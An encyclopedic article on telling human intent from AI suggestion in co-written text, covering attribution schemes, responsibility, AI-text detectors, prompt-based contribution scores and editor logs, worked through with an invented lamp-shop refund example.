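# Separating human intent from model suggestion in work done jointly with AI

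## Words, ideas and decisions: what there is to separate

When people write, program or make decisions with an AI system that suggests text or actions, the result mixes what they intended with what the model proposed. Separating the two means working out which parts of a given letter, program or decision came from the person and which the person adopted from the model. The evidence includes the finished text, logs of the work and the person's memory, and each has gaps.

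Researchers in human-computer interaction call work mixed-initiative when a person and a program both propose and make changes to the same product. A suggestion is any text, code or action that a model proposes and a person can accept, edit or reject. Most current systems of this kind run on large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to produce plausible continuations.

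### From a calendar assistant to agents

The idea is older than language models. In the late 1990s, interface researchers disagreed about whether to focus on software "agents" that sense what a user is doing and act on the user's behalf, or on better direct manipulation, where the user operates buttons, menus and objects. In 1999, Eric Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* for combining the two. He listed twelve principles for doing so, including that software should take into account its uncertainty about what the user wants, ask when the answer matters, and let the user finish or correct what it has started.

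His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut scanned each message the user opened and estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save, depending on which option had the highest expected utility. The expected utility of each option is p times its value if the user wants an appointment, plus (1 − p) times its value if the user doesn't. In an example with invented numbers, those two values are 1 and 0 for acting, 0.4 and 0.8 for doing nothing, and 0.8 and 0.6 for asking. Doing nothing is then best when p is below one third, asking is best between one third and three quarters, and acting is best above three quarters.

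In this calculation the user's goal exists before the program does anything, so the program's guess about it can be right or wrong. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 interactive AI systems in *How Systems Treat Intent* and argue that this no longer holds in general. Older systems matched what a user did against a known stock of plans or actions. Users of current systems can ask for almost anything, often before they have settled what they want. There may then be no complete intent for the system to recognise, which accounts for much of the difficulty in separating intent from suggestion.

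Assistance now comes in three main forms.

Inline completion shows a short continuation at the cursor while the person types. The writing tool in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) limits each suggestion to one sentence of at most 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), partly to keep the suggestions from overwhelming the writer's voice.

The model may also write a full draft, which the person edits. The person then contributes the request, the changes and the decision to keep the rest.

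An agent goes further and carries out a series of actions, such as changing files and running commands. It may stop at a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. LookOut's question to the user was a precursor to this prompt. Writing is moving in the same direction, according to *Who Asked for This?* (2026), which cites an OpenAI study finding that writing accounts for about 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT.

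### Who wrote it, who thought of it, who decided

Mixed-initiative writing is usually described as a process in which the model contributes candidates and the writer accepts, edits, replaces or rejects them. *Incipit* (2026), a tool for literary authors, follows the same description. The writer makes the final decision, but the idea being approved could have come from either the writer or the model.

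In an invented case, a shop's customer service clerk is answering a complaint and means only to apologise. The clerk types, "We are sorry that your lamp arrived broken." The model adds, "You will receive a full refund within ten days." The clerk accepts the sentence and sends the message.

Who produced the words? The clerk wrote eight of them and the model nine. A log of the session would settle this.

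The idea of apologizing came from the clerk. Judging by the exchange between the clerk and the model, the ideas of a refund and a deadline came from the model. But if the shop's manager had put a refund policy into the model's instructions, the refund idea would trace back to the manager, whose part neither the clerk nor the customer can see.

The clerk decided to send the reply, since in this setup the model cannot send anything. But the same keystroke also committed the shop to paying a refund. If the clerk read the second sentence and thought it fair, the clerk decided on the refund too. If the clerk only skimmed it, it is hard to say that anyone did.

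Small changes to the story can change one answer without changing the others. If the clerk deletes the model's sentence and types "We'll have your money back to you in ten days" instead, every word is the clerk's, but the refund is still the model's idea. If the clerk plans the refund from the start and asks for "an apology, refund in ten days, keep it friendly", every word is the model's, but the idea and the decision are the clerk's. The percentage of AI-written text is a poor guide to where the refund came from, because it would be higher in the second case even though the model suggested the refund only in the first.

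Ram and colleagues draw the same line across the systems they reviewed. A program can generate nearly all of the content and add nothing to the intent if the user already had a fixed aim and edits the output to fit it. When the user picks from options the program generated, the user's aim depends partly on which options appeared. They also separate taking the initiative from shaping intent. A program that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative but can leave the user's aim unchanged, whereas a program that silently fills in a default shapes the aim without visibly taking the initiative.

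Users also seem to care about these differences. *PeerPen* (2026) studied AI help for people who answer others in online mental health forums. Participants' sense of ownership depended on how they had contributed during the writing, and those who first wrote what they wanted to say and then had the AI revise it often called the result a collaboration. These findings are about how people feel about authorship, which can differ from who contributed what.

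### Prior intent, and what accepting a suggestion shows

Prior intent is what the person meant to say or do before seeing the suggestion. It is narrower than intention in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates an intention for the future, such as planning to write a book review, from an intention in action, which a person has while acting. Someone can wave an arm intentionally without having planned to. Similarly, the clerk who reads the refund sentence and sends it promises a refund on purpose, but had no prior intent to promise anything. If asked afterwards "did you mean to offer a refund?", the clerk can honestly answer yes.

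There is also an awkward middle case. The encyclopedia's example, which goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, is a man paid to pump water into a house who keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. He poisons the household intentionally, although that was never his aim. A clerk who notices the refund but sends the message anyway, for the sake of the apology, is in a milder version of his position.

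Ram and colleagues also distinguish three ways in which prior intent can be incomplete. The clerk might have wanted to offer some remedy without caring which. The clerk might have had the ten-day refund in mind but not typed it yet. Or the clerk might have been undecided, would have turned some remedies down, and found out which one they wanted only on seeing it. These three states of mind, and the original one in which the clerk wanted only to apologise, can all leave the same text and the same record of a keystroke.

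People sometimes accept suggestions that say things they had not meant to say. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about the effects of social media with an inline assistant, then interviewed them straight afterwards while replaying the session on screen. Most gave broad agreement as their main reason for accepting a suggestion, and for some it was enough that the text did not contradict what they were going to say. One participant agreed with points they "hadn't actually thought of" while writing. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could always change the text later. The interviews show that this happens and how writers experience it, but not how often it happens with an ordinary tool, because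 the researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side.

A participant in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) described a suggestion that linked database behaviour to a memory fault. The participant had never made that connection, but said that "it became like a kind of my idea". Others in the same study used the AI when they knew exactly what they wanted to say but could not find the phrasing. Both kinds of user accept the AI's suggestions, but only the second kind already intended to say what the suggestion says.

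Full drafts raise the same problem. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people first wrote a paragraph giving their own opinion and then edited an AI version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph had. The model may have found words for a view they already held, or their view may have shifted slightly to fit the words, and the preference alone doesn't show which.

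A person's later defence of a text is weak evidence that they chose it, and weaker evidence that they intended what it says beforehand. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and pick the better one. On four trials per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected. A clerk writing to a customer would probably notice more swaps, because the study's texts were unfamiliar and the choices had no consequences for the participants.

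Acceptance carries some information, because participants in Bhat and colleagues' study also rejected suggestions that clashed with their views, experience or voice. Accepting a suggestion probably means that the person, so far as they read it, had no strong objection at that moment.

### Six facets of AI assistance

Several labels might record all this if one cannot. *Who Asked for This?* argues that when a passage goes through several rounds, a tag reading "human" or "AI" cannot explain how proofreading, revising and rewriting each changed it. *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, April 2026) offers a more detailed vocabulary in which an author declares a level on each of six scales. Form, Generation and Evaluation are the core scales, and the other three are optional extensions.

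| Facet | What it records | Levels | The clerk's refund sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Changes to an existing version | F0 none, F1 spelling, F2 grammar, F3 local style, F4 restructuring | F0 |
| Generation | How the text came about | G0 human, G1 completion, G2 simple prompt, G3 detailed prompt, G4 conversation, G5 multi-step pipeline | G1 |
| Evaluation | Who checked it | E0 nobody, E1 software only, E2 a person in part, E3 a person in full, E4 several stages or independent reviewers | E3 if the clerk read it, E0 if not |
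| Intent | Why the author used AI | I0 no use or unspecified, I1 correction, I2 transforming existing text, I3 new text, I4 ideas and argument | I3, arguably I4 |
| Control | Who directed the process | C0 human, C1 AI within narrow limits, C2 guided interaction, C3 mostly AI with human approval, C4 largely automatic | C3 |
| Traceability | Whether anyone can reconstruct the process | T0 no record, T1 informal notes, T2 prompts or excerpts, T3 full logs and versions, T4 independently verifiable | T0, or up to T3 if the tool keeps logs |

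In the clerk's case, the scheme's Generation rating answers the question about words, and its Control and Evaluation ratings together come close to answering the one about the decision. A manager should worry far more about a message marked G1 and E0 than about one marked G1 and E3.

Xexéo's scheme handles the question about ideas less well. Its Intent facet records what the author used the AI for, which differs from prior intent. The clerk may have switched on completion only to type faster, while the model added a new commitment, and no level records this difference between purpose and effect. The scheme also labels running text in units no smaller than a paragraph, so the clerk's two sentences would share one label, although one is entirely human and the other is a promise the model supplied.

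The author declares the levels, so E3 means that the clerk claims to have read the message. Xexéo presents the scheme as a proposal that needs testing, including on whether different people would assign the same levels. He rates the traceability of his own article T2 in one passage and T3 in another, which suggests that consistent rating is difficult.

### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the shop does not give refunds for broken lamps, and the customer insists on the promise. Asking who is responsible now means at least three things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates these from a fourth, the duties that come with a role.

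A party is causally responsible for an outcome if its own input made a difference to that outcome. Someone is morally responsible if they brought the outcome about voluntarily and could have foreseen it, so that they can fairly be asked for reasons, or blamed if they fell short of what they owed others. Someone is legally responsible if the law makes them pay compensation or face punishment for the outcome.

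The model's suggestion and the clerk's keystroke both pass the causal test, since the customer would have had no promise if either had been missing. Porter and colleagues ask only whether a party was a cause, and leave the size of its contribution to formal measures of responsibility. They hold that an AI system can be a cause and can be assigned tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Whether the clerk is to blame depends on whether the clerk read the sentence, knew the refund policy, and had time to check, none of which is recorded in the message.

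Legal responsibility may fall on yet another party. Employers can be liable for wrongs their employees commit, and *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can bear such vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally. In a real case similar to the clerk's, but with no clerk involved, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that they could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow such claims once travel was complete. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot, and ordered it to pay $812.02 without needing to decide whose idea the refund was.

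### Who needs the answers

A supervisor needs to know about decisions. If clerks accept the model's sentences about refunds without considering them, the shop's refund policy is in practice whatever the model tends to write, and an approval step does little to change that.

An auditor who finds forty unauthorised refund promises needs to know whether the idea came from the clerks, who would then need training or discipline, or from the model, whose instructions the shop would have to change. The forty messages may look the same either way, and few of the systems that Ram and colleagues reviewed record which party introduced an aim. Tools that keep process records, which are logs made during the work, can fill part of this gap.

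The person who gets the blame needs all three answers. Porter and colleagues describe how the human nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame for failures further up, a position others call the "moral crumple zone" or, in law, the "liability sink". They cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The clerk is exposed in the same way, as the last person to handle the message. The separation can also count against the clerk. A clerk who knew that the shop gave no refunds, read the sentence and sent it anyway gains little by pointing out that the model wrote it.

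Credit can also go to the wrong party. *Authorship Drift* (2026) notes that earlier studies found differences between the authorship people claim and their measured contribution. If the lamp's owner thanks the clerk for a generous offer, the clerk may well accept the thanks, and may by then remember the offer as their own.

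## What the finished text and the prompt reveal

A customer, teacher or journal editor usually sees only the finished text, and sometimes the prompt. Software can often identify from the text who produced the words, but identifying whose ideas they express is much harder.

### Detectors and what they respond to

Most programs that label text as human or machine use surprisal, training examples or both. Surprisal measures how improbable a text is under a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the surprisal of the actual next token is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has about 6.9. The surprisal of a text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

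Models favour probable tokens, so the text they generate tends to have low surprisal. The simplest detectors flag text whose surprisal falls below a threshold. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with other wordings the model could have produced at each point, and Binoculars compares the probabilities from two related models. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, are trained on very large collections of human text and AI-written counterparts. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, also describe newer detectors that have a model rewrite the text and measure how much it changes, since models alter machine-written text less than human text. They set aside watermarks and searches of a provider's logs, which need the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

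The commercial detectors now do well on text that comes entirely from a person or entirely from a model. For *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews of scientific papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had seven language models produce versions with varying amounts of human input. The table gives the share of reviews that each detector labelled "AI" in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

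| How the review came about | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 0% | 1.0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished the language | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| A model expanded key points from a person's review | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| A model wrote it from the paper, the guidelines and general reviewing tips | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

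Both products can also label a review "Mixed", which seems right for one that a model expanded from a person's key points. Pangram gave that label to only 5.8% of these reviews. The key points averaged 163 words and the expanded reviews 679, so the model did write most of the words. But a reviewer who worked out every criticism and had a model write them up would get the same label as one who never read the paper. Pangram's maker reported that 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes many reviews with substantial human input.

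Even a 3% error rate on polished reviews could lead to many false accusations at a large conference. NeurIPS handled more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used a model only for polishing, that rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations.

Other tests found much higher flag rates for lightly edited text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of abstracts that a model had lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. That study used different texts and editing instructions from Saha and colleagues, and it also defined a flag differently. If "Mixed" counts as a flag, the two products flag about 25% and 90% of the polished reviews in Saha and colleagues' test, instead of 3%. Anyone who quotes an error rate for AI-edited text therefore has to say which answer they count as an error.

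Perrone and Romano designed their test to separate the origin of the content from the origin of the wording. They took 1,800 human texts (news, stories and web pages) and compared four versions of each: the human text, a text a model wrote directly, a model's rewrite of the human text, and the model's rewrite of its own text. They set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91.2% of the texts that models wrote directly but only 30.8% of the rewritten human texts. For Binoculars, the figures were 93.5% and 15.1%. When a model rewrote its own text, Fast-DetectGPT still caught 78.3% and Binoculars 83.0%.

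Although a model produced the final wording of both kinds of rewrite, these detectors may be responding to wording kept from the original rather than to whose ideas the text contains. A model that rewrites a person's text may keep many of the person's words and sentence patterns, whereas a model that rewrites its own text has only machine phrasing to keep. Perrone and Romano found that the gap was associated with how heavily the model had changed the text as well as with the text's origin, and they do not claim to have isolated the effect of origin.

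Finer-grained detectors try to identify which words in a mixed document the machine wrote. For *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase selected passages, over several rounds, in 11,200 human texts averaging almost 4,000 words. They labelled each word in a paraphrased passage as the machine's unless it was already in the original passage, in which case it kept its earlier label. Detectors that rely on surprisal and similar statistics did about as well as guessing. DeBERTa, a language model the researchers trained on labelled examples, reached an F1 score of 0.83 for words and 0.97 for sentences. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) It also estimated the machine's share of each document to within two percentage points on average. But it did much worse when the researchers trained it on one way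 of revising text and tested it on another.

The models in this dataset only paraphrased. Paraphrased passages make up 36% of the average document, but if the paraphrases were faithful, none of its ideas came from a model. A perfect word-level detector would report somewhat less than 36%, because words kept from the original passage still count as human. That figure would be accurate for the wording, but it would not measure the machine's share of the thinking.

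Ordinary co-writing is also messier than these test sets. In the study *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), 99 people wrote in an editor that logged how each text was written, and 74% of the texts mixed human and AI writing. According to Perrone and Romano's summary of that work, artificial datasets differ from such texts in how much of the wording is AI-written, how often the text switches between human and AI writing, and how different the human and AI language is. Giving a whole document a single label also requires a cut-off for the share of AI words that makes it count as AI. Datasets that label a text as AI if AI was involved at all implicitly set this cut-off at almost zero.

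### Who contributed the insight

Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish a review but not to supply its content, so they need to know whose ideas the review contains. One respondent to the reviewer survey in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) advised colleagues "to separate judgment from expression" by forming every evaluation first and using the model only for wording. A detector of AI-written words can't show whether a reviewer did this.

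Even the reviewer may not know which criticisms came from the model. Saha and colleagues noticed that models they had asked only to polish a review sometimes added new criticisms. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or allowed more words than the draft had. A reviewer who wanted help only with grammar could then submit a point they had never thought of.

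Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, tried to detect the source of the point itself. They call the substantive point of a review sentence, apart from its wording, an insight. Their dataset, InsightTrace, starts from 4,057 scientific papers and 12,660 human reviews from before 2022, when reviewers were unlikely to have had AI help. It has four levels of AI involvement:

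- the original human review
- a model's paraphrase of that review
- a review that a model developed from the paper and three to five criticisms copied word for word from the human review
- a review that a model wrote from the paper alone

GPT-4o, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 each produced their own versions.

The researchers labelled every sentence in the original reviews as a human insight and every sentence in the reviews written from the paper alone as an AI insight. For the paraphrased and expanded reviews, GPT-4o compared each sentence with what the person had supplied and labelled it human if the point followed fully from that material, hybrid if it followed in part, and AI if none of it did. By this measure, about 91% of the sentences in GPT-4o's paraphrases were labelled human. In its expanded reviews, 27% were human and 69% hybrid.

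So for the two levels where the human and the model both contributed, the "true" answers are a model's judgement, and in part GPT-4o's judgement of its own output. The dataset also has no reviews that a model drafted and a person then edited. Zou and colleagues left these out because experts may edit differently when they know someone will study their edits, and because real reviewing rarely leaves a record of the edits. These reasons are sensible, but the study therefore has no data on people who start from the model's text and change it, as many users of drafting tools do.

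Their classifier, InsightShield, takes in the paper, the sentence and the sentences on either side. In the first stage of training, it learns to predict both who contributed the insight and who wrote the words, and it identifies the writer correctly about 96% of the time. Since human wording and human insight usually go together in the training data, the classifier may be inferring the source of the insight from the style. In the second stage, the researchers freeze both predictors and train a new layer that alters their input. They reward the layer for pushing the two old predictors towards random guessing and for letting a new predictor still identify the source of the insight. This should reduce the classifier's dependence on style.

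To check, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the AI-written test sentences in two steps. It first removed stylistic signs such as first-person phrases, hedges and stock transitions. It then reduced each sentence to a plain statement. For example, a recommendation to add ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) became "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper."

Zou and colleagues summarize the effect as a drop in F1 from about 90% to about 60%. On GPT-4o's reviews, the classifier fell from 91% on the original sentences to 58% on the plainest ones without its second training stage, and from 94% to 67% with it. By the study's counts, a program that labeled every sentence human would score about 40%, so the classifier picks up something besides style.

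It is hard to say how much the classifier picks up. The researchers left the sentences from the original human reviews as they were, and these make up a quarter of the GPT-4o test set, so their style could still give them away. On the other hand, the classifier was trained on ordinary sentences, and some of the fall may come from its unfamiliarity with stripped-down ones.

The classifier also uses its other inputs oddly. Without access to the paper, it did slightly better on the plainest version of GPT-4o's reviews (71%) but worse on the other two models' reviews. The neighbouring sentences mattered mostly as a hint about who was contributing in that part of the review. When the researchers swapped them for sentences from an unrelated review with the same label, the score on the original test sentences went from 0.92 to 0.93. When the new neighbours had a different label, it dropped to 0.32.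 Where a sentence's real neighbours had different labels from each other, as they often do when the person and the model take turns contributing points, the classifier scored only 0.53.

The more useful finding may be where the insights came from. GPT-4o sorted them into five sources.

| Source of the insight | Human | Hybrid | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General points that need no access to the paper | 18.0% | 29.8% | 44.5% |
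| Statements already in the paper | 21.9% | 28.5% | 38.6% |
| Reasoning from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Outside knowledge, such as earlier work | 28.0% | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Judgement from experience | 28.9% | 25.3% | 11.1% |

Human insights drew on outside knowledge about ten times as often as AI insights and more often named something concrete, such as a table or an equation (23.4% against 4.3%). But the human insights weren't clearly better. The models that scored quality agreed poorly with each other, and they marked a larger share of the checkable claims as wrong in the human insights than in the AI ones (33.8% against 25.4%).

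These differences can suggest who contributed a point but can't prove it. Suppose human and AI insights are equally common and there are no hybrids. A point that uses outside knowledge is then human about nine times in ten. A general point comes from the AI about seven times in ten, so an editor who attributed every general point to a model would be wrong about three times in ten. The models in the study had only the paper to work from. A model that can search the literature would probably use more outside knowledge, which would narrow the difference on that measure.

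### Scoring the person's share from the prompt

If the prompt is available, an evaluator can ask how much of the finished text it accounts for. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a score between "all human" and "all machine".

1. A language model computes the surprisal of the text without the input, I(y).
2. The same model computes the surprisal of the text with the input in front of it, I(y|x).
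3. The score is 1 − I(y|x)/I(y), the fraction of the surprisal that the input removes.

If a text has 100 nats of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. A prompt that makes the exact text almost certain gives a score near 1, and a prompt that doesn't change the text's probability gives 0. The score is negative if the prompt makes the text less likely.

The lamp shop clerk's request shows the appeal of this. The clerk asks for "an apology, refund in ten days, keep it friendly", and the model writes every word, so a word count gives the clerk no credit. But the request makes "refund" and "ten days" much easier to predict, so the score credits them to the clerk. If the clerk had asked only for an apology, the refund would have remained hard to predict and the model would have received the credit. The score therefore gives some credit for ideas, but only through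 the exact words that an idea makes more predictable.

Xie and colleagues checked the score on texts that models produced from four kinds of input: a full draft to polish, a summary, a title and a subject alone. The average score fell in that order, as it should. *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) repeated the check on 30 news items with Llama-3.1-8B and found averages of 0.85, 0.71, 0.54 and 0.49.

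The order of these scores means more than their size. The last one seems too high as a share of authorship, since someone who names a subject and leaves the rest to the model has hardly written half an article. It is probably high partly because the comparison starts from a model with no input, so even a hint about the topic and the kind of text removes a lot of surprisal.

When human judges compared pairs of texts, the score agreed with 96% of their judgements. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the pairs came from the same four kinds of input, so the judges were largely confirming the same order. The score also held up when the model was prompted to use rare words or imitate human style. Xie and colleagues caution that supplying information is not the same as creativity or authorship.

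### Random identifiers that earn credit

Amin and colleagues object that the four kinds of input can't show what the score measures. A full draft contains more information than a title and also more of the article's substance, so a score that tracked only copyable information would rank the inputs the same way as one that tracked substance. Telling the two apart requires adding information without changing the substance.

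They did this with random identifiers such as the code PX-7A9-A11 and the made-up measurement 244.6 ms. They had models write news articles from titles, added a line with eight identifiers to the end of each article, and computed the score with three prompts. One prompt contained the matching identifiers, one contained none, and one contained different identifiers of the same form. The article and its added line stayed the same, so only the prompt could change the score.

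Putting the matching identifiers in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points out of 100, depending on the model. The score rose in all 2,100 cases (300 news items with each of seven models). For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 17 to 68, from mostly machine to mostly human, though the text was the same. The matching identifiers raised the score by 16 to 29 points more than different ones did. The rest of the gain came from the form of the added line, which is easier to predict when the prompt contains any identifiers of that kind. On scientific abstracts, tested with three of the models, the matching identifiers added 43 to 47 points.

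A user can get the effect without editing the finished article. When the request told the model to include the identifiers in the article, scores were 13 to 27 points higher than with a plain request. On the 30 news items, adding identifiers to a request with only a title raised scores by 20 points. Replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas had raised them by 17.

The same articles also scored differently depending on which version of the prompt the evaluator had. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's articles averaged 0.85 with the full prompt and 0.15 with the identifiers removed from it. Something similar could happen in the lamp shop without any trick. If the manager has put the refund policy into the model's instructions, an evaluator who has those instructions will find the refund easy to predict and credit it to the human side, while an evaluator who has only what the clerk typed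 will credit it to the model. The first evaluator could also easily credit the clerk for what the manager contributed.

A short derivation explains why a few strings weigh so much. Cut the text into consecutive parts, such as the article and the line of identifiers. Let S be the surprisal of a part given the text before it, and T its surprisal when the prompt is there too. The probabilities of successive parts multiply, so their surprisals add up: I(y) is the sum of all the S values and I(y|x) is the sum of all the T values. Therefore

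1 − I(y|x)/I(y) = sum of (S − T)/I(y) = sum of [S/I(y)] × [1 − T/S].

The factor 1 − T/S is the score the part would get on its own, and S/I(y) is the part's share of the total surprisal. The score of the whole text is therefore an average of its parts' scores, weighted by surprisal. A part's length and importance affect the total score only through its surprisal.

If a prompt reduces an article's surprisal from 400 nats to 240, the article scores 0.40. If it also reduces the surprisal of the identifiers that follow from 100 nats to 5, they score 0.95. The total falls from 500 nats to 245, which gives a score of 0.51, the average of the two scores weighted by their original surprisal. The identifiers raise the score from 0.40 to 0.51 even though they add nothing to the article's content.

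Real identifiers carry more weight in the total than those in this example. Fluent text from a model has about one nat of surprisal per token and a random code has several, so eight identifiers carried about half the surprisal of a 200-word article by Llama-3.1-8B. Under the formula, identifiers pull the total towards their own high score, so they should raise the score of someone who supplied only a subject or a title, but not of someone who supplied a full draft. In the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, they added about 14 points for subjects and titles and roughly zero for polished drafts. More ordinary additions carry little surprisal and so add little to the score; requiring two particular words in the article added about 3 points.

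Xie and colleagues also offer an estimate for when the prompt is lost. It replaces I(y|x) with a fixed allowance for each token, so more surprising text appears more human. Because the identifiers are rare, they raised this estimate too, from an average of 0.36 to 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B's articles.

Amin and colleagues accept that the identifiers are information the person supplied, and that in a laboratory protocol an identifier may be exactly what matters. They object that the score can't distinguish such a protocol from a news story in which the identifiers change no event or claim. Filtering out codes and numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because names, quotations and technical terms receive credit in the same way, and the filter would also remove real measurements that a person had contributed. Credit for a prompt also doesn't settle legal authorship, since the US Copyright Office holds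 that merely providing prompts doesn't make someone the author of the output.

The test covers only English news and scientific abstracts, and each model scored its own output, which may make the scores unusually sensitive to exact strings. A human reader would also notice a news story full of meaningless codes. Even so, if someone can raise the score from 0.17 to 0.68 without changing the article, the score doesn't measure what the person contributed to it.

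### One prompt with two possible histories

Even a version of the score that ignored irrelevant strings would still count the prompt as the person's own work. Suppose the clerk asks a chatbot how to placate angry customers, and the chatbot suggests a refund within ten days. The next day, the clerk opens the shop's writing tool and types, "An apology, refund in ten days, keep it friendly." Another clerk thinks of the refund unaided and types the same request. The prompts and the resulting messages are identical, even though only the second clerk came up with the refund.

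Amin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the evaluator's error in this situation. In one history, the person did the work behind the prompt, and their true contribution is c, on whatever scale the evaluator has chosen. In the other, an earlier model did that work, and the person's contribution is 0. The evaluator sees the same prompt and text in both histories, so they must give the same answer, a. The errors are |a − c| in the first history and |a| in the second. They add up to at least c, so at least one of them is c/2 or more.

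With c = 0.8, the safest answer is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 in both histories. An answer of 0.7 is wrong by 0.1 for the clerk who thought of the refund and by 0.7 for the clerk who got it from the chatbot. If more than two histories fit the evidence, then by the same argument the worst-case error is at least half the difference between the highest and lowest contributions among them, and choosing the answer at random doesn't help.

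This possible error grows as the prompt and text seem to establish more about the person, because c is larger. A more capable model can estimate which history is more common, but it can't determine which one happened if the evidence is the same for both. The problem can arise without any cheating, because templates, retrieved documents and text from earlier conversations all end up in ordinary prompts.

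The bound describes the worst case, but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Amin and colleagues accept that estimates can be accurate on average where people work in a stable and familiar way, and that detectors can succeed where human and machine text differ. Suppose that 95% of the prompts in an office are the writers' own work, with a contribution of 0.8 each, and that a model produced the other 5%, with a contribution of 0. An evaluator who always answers 0.8 has an average error of only 0.04, which is good enough to estimate how much the office as a whole relies on AI. But the answer is wrong by 0.8 for every prompt the model produced, and the evaluator can't tell which prompts those are.

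To do better on a single document, the evaluator needs evidence that rules out one of the histories, such as an authenticated log of the session or a record of revisions. But even a complete log of the shop's writing tool would not distinguish the two clerks, because one of them got the idea in a conversation elsewhere.

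## Records kept by writing tools

A writing tool's process record may contain keystrokes, pastes, prompts, the suggestions the tool showed, whether the writer accepted or dismissed each one, and later edits. If someone writes a text entirely inside one tool, a reader can tell from the log who produced which words with almost no guessing.

### How a sentence gets its label

In *CoAuthor* (2022), Lee, Liang and Yang published logs of 1,445 sessions in which 63 people wrote stories and essays with GPT-3, an early large language model. When a writer pressed the Tab key, the editor suggested five continuations. It logged every event with its time, its source and the state of the document. *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), an analysis of the same logs, reports 17 pieces of information per event.

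If the lamp shop's clerk had used this editor, the log would look roughly like this (with the keystrokes merged and minor events left out):

| | Event | Source | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-insert | User | The clerk types "We are sorry that your lamp arrived broken." |
| 2 | suggestion-get | User | The clerk presses Tab |
| 3 | suggestion-open | System | The editor shows five continuations |
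| 4 | suggestion-select | User | The clerk picks "You will receive a full refund within ten days." |
| 5 | text-insert | System | The editor inserts that sentence |

Each sentence takes its label from the source of the event that inserted it. The apology came from the user in row 1, so it counts as the clerk's. The refund sentence came from the system in row 5, so it counts as the model's, regardless of the clerk's choice in row 4. If the clerk later types "fourteen" over "ten", the log records a deletion and an insertion by the user, and only that word becomes the clerk's.

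On average, writers in the study accepted a continuation 72.3% of the times they asked for one, and wrote 72.6% of the final text themselves. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since a writer who asks once, accepts, and types everything else has an acceptance rate of 100% but has still written nearly the whole text. Writers were also instructed to collaborate with the system, so the acceptance rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

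Lee and colleagues looked for the model's ideas as well, by checking for names that first appeared in an accepted suggestion. In the stories, 13% of accepted suggestions introduced a new name, and writers reused 20% of those names in what they wrote next. In one story, the model introduced a specialist called Dr. John, and the plot came to depend on another character standing in for him during his vacation. Anything the writer typed about Dr. John counts as the writer's own text. Checking for names misses ideas that have no name attached, so it probably understates the model's influence.

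### What happens when writers see the labels

Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023), in *The HaLLMark Effect*, built an editor that shows the labels as the writer works. It links each prompt to the text it produced, highlights pasted model text as "AI-written", and displays a running percentage. If the writer rewords part of a highlighted passage, the editor removes the highlight from that part. Writers can also mark text as "AI-influenced" by hand. The researchers had tried to detect influence automatically with a text-similarity score and an AI detector, but found neither reliable enough.

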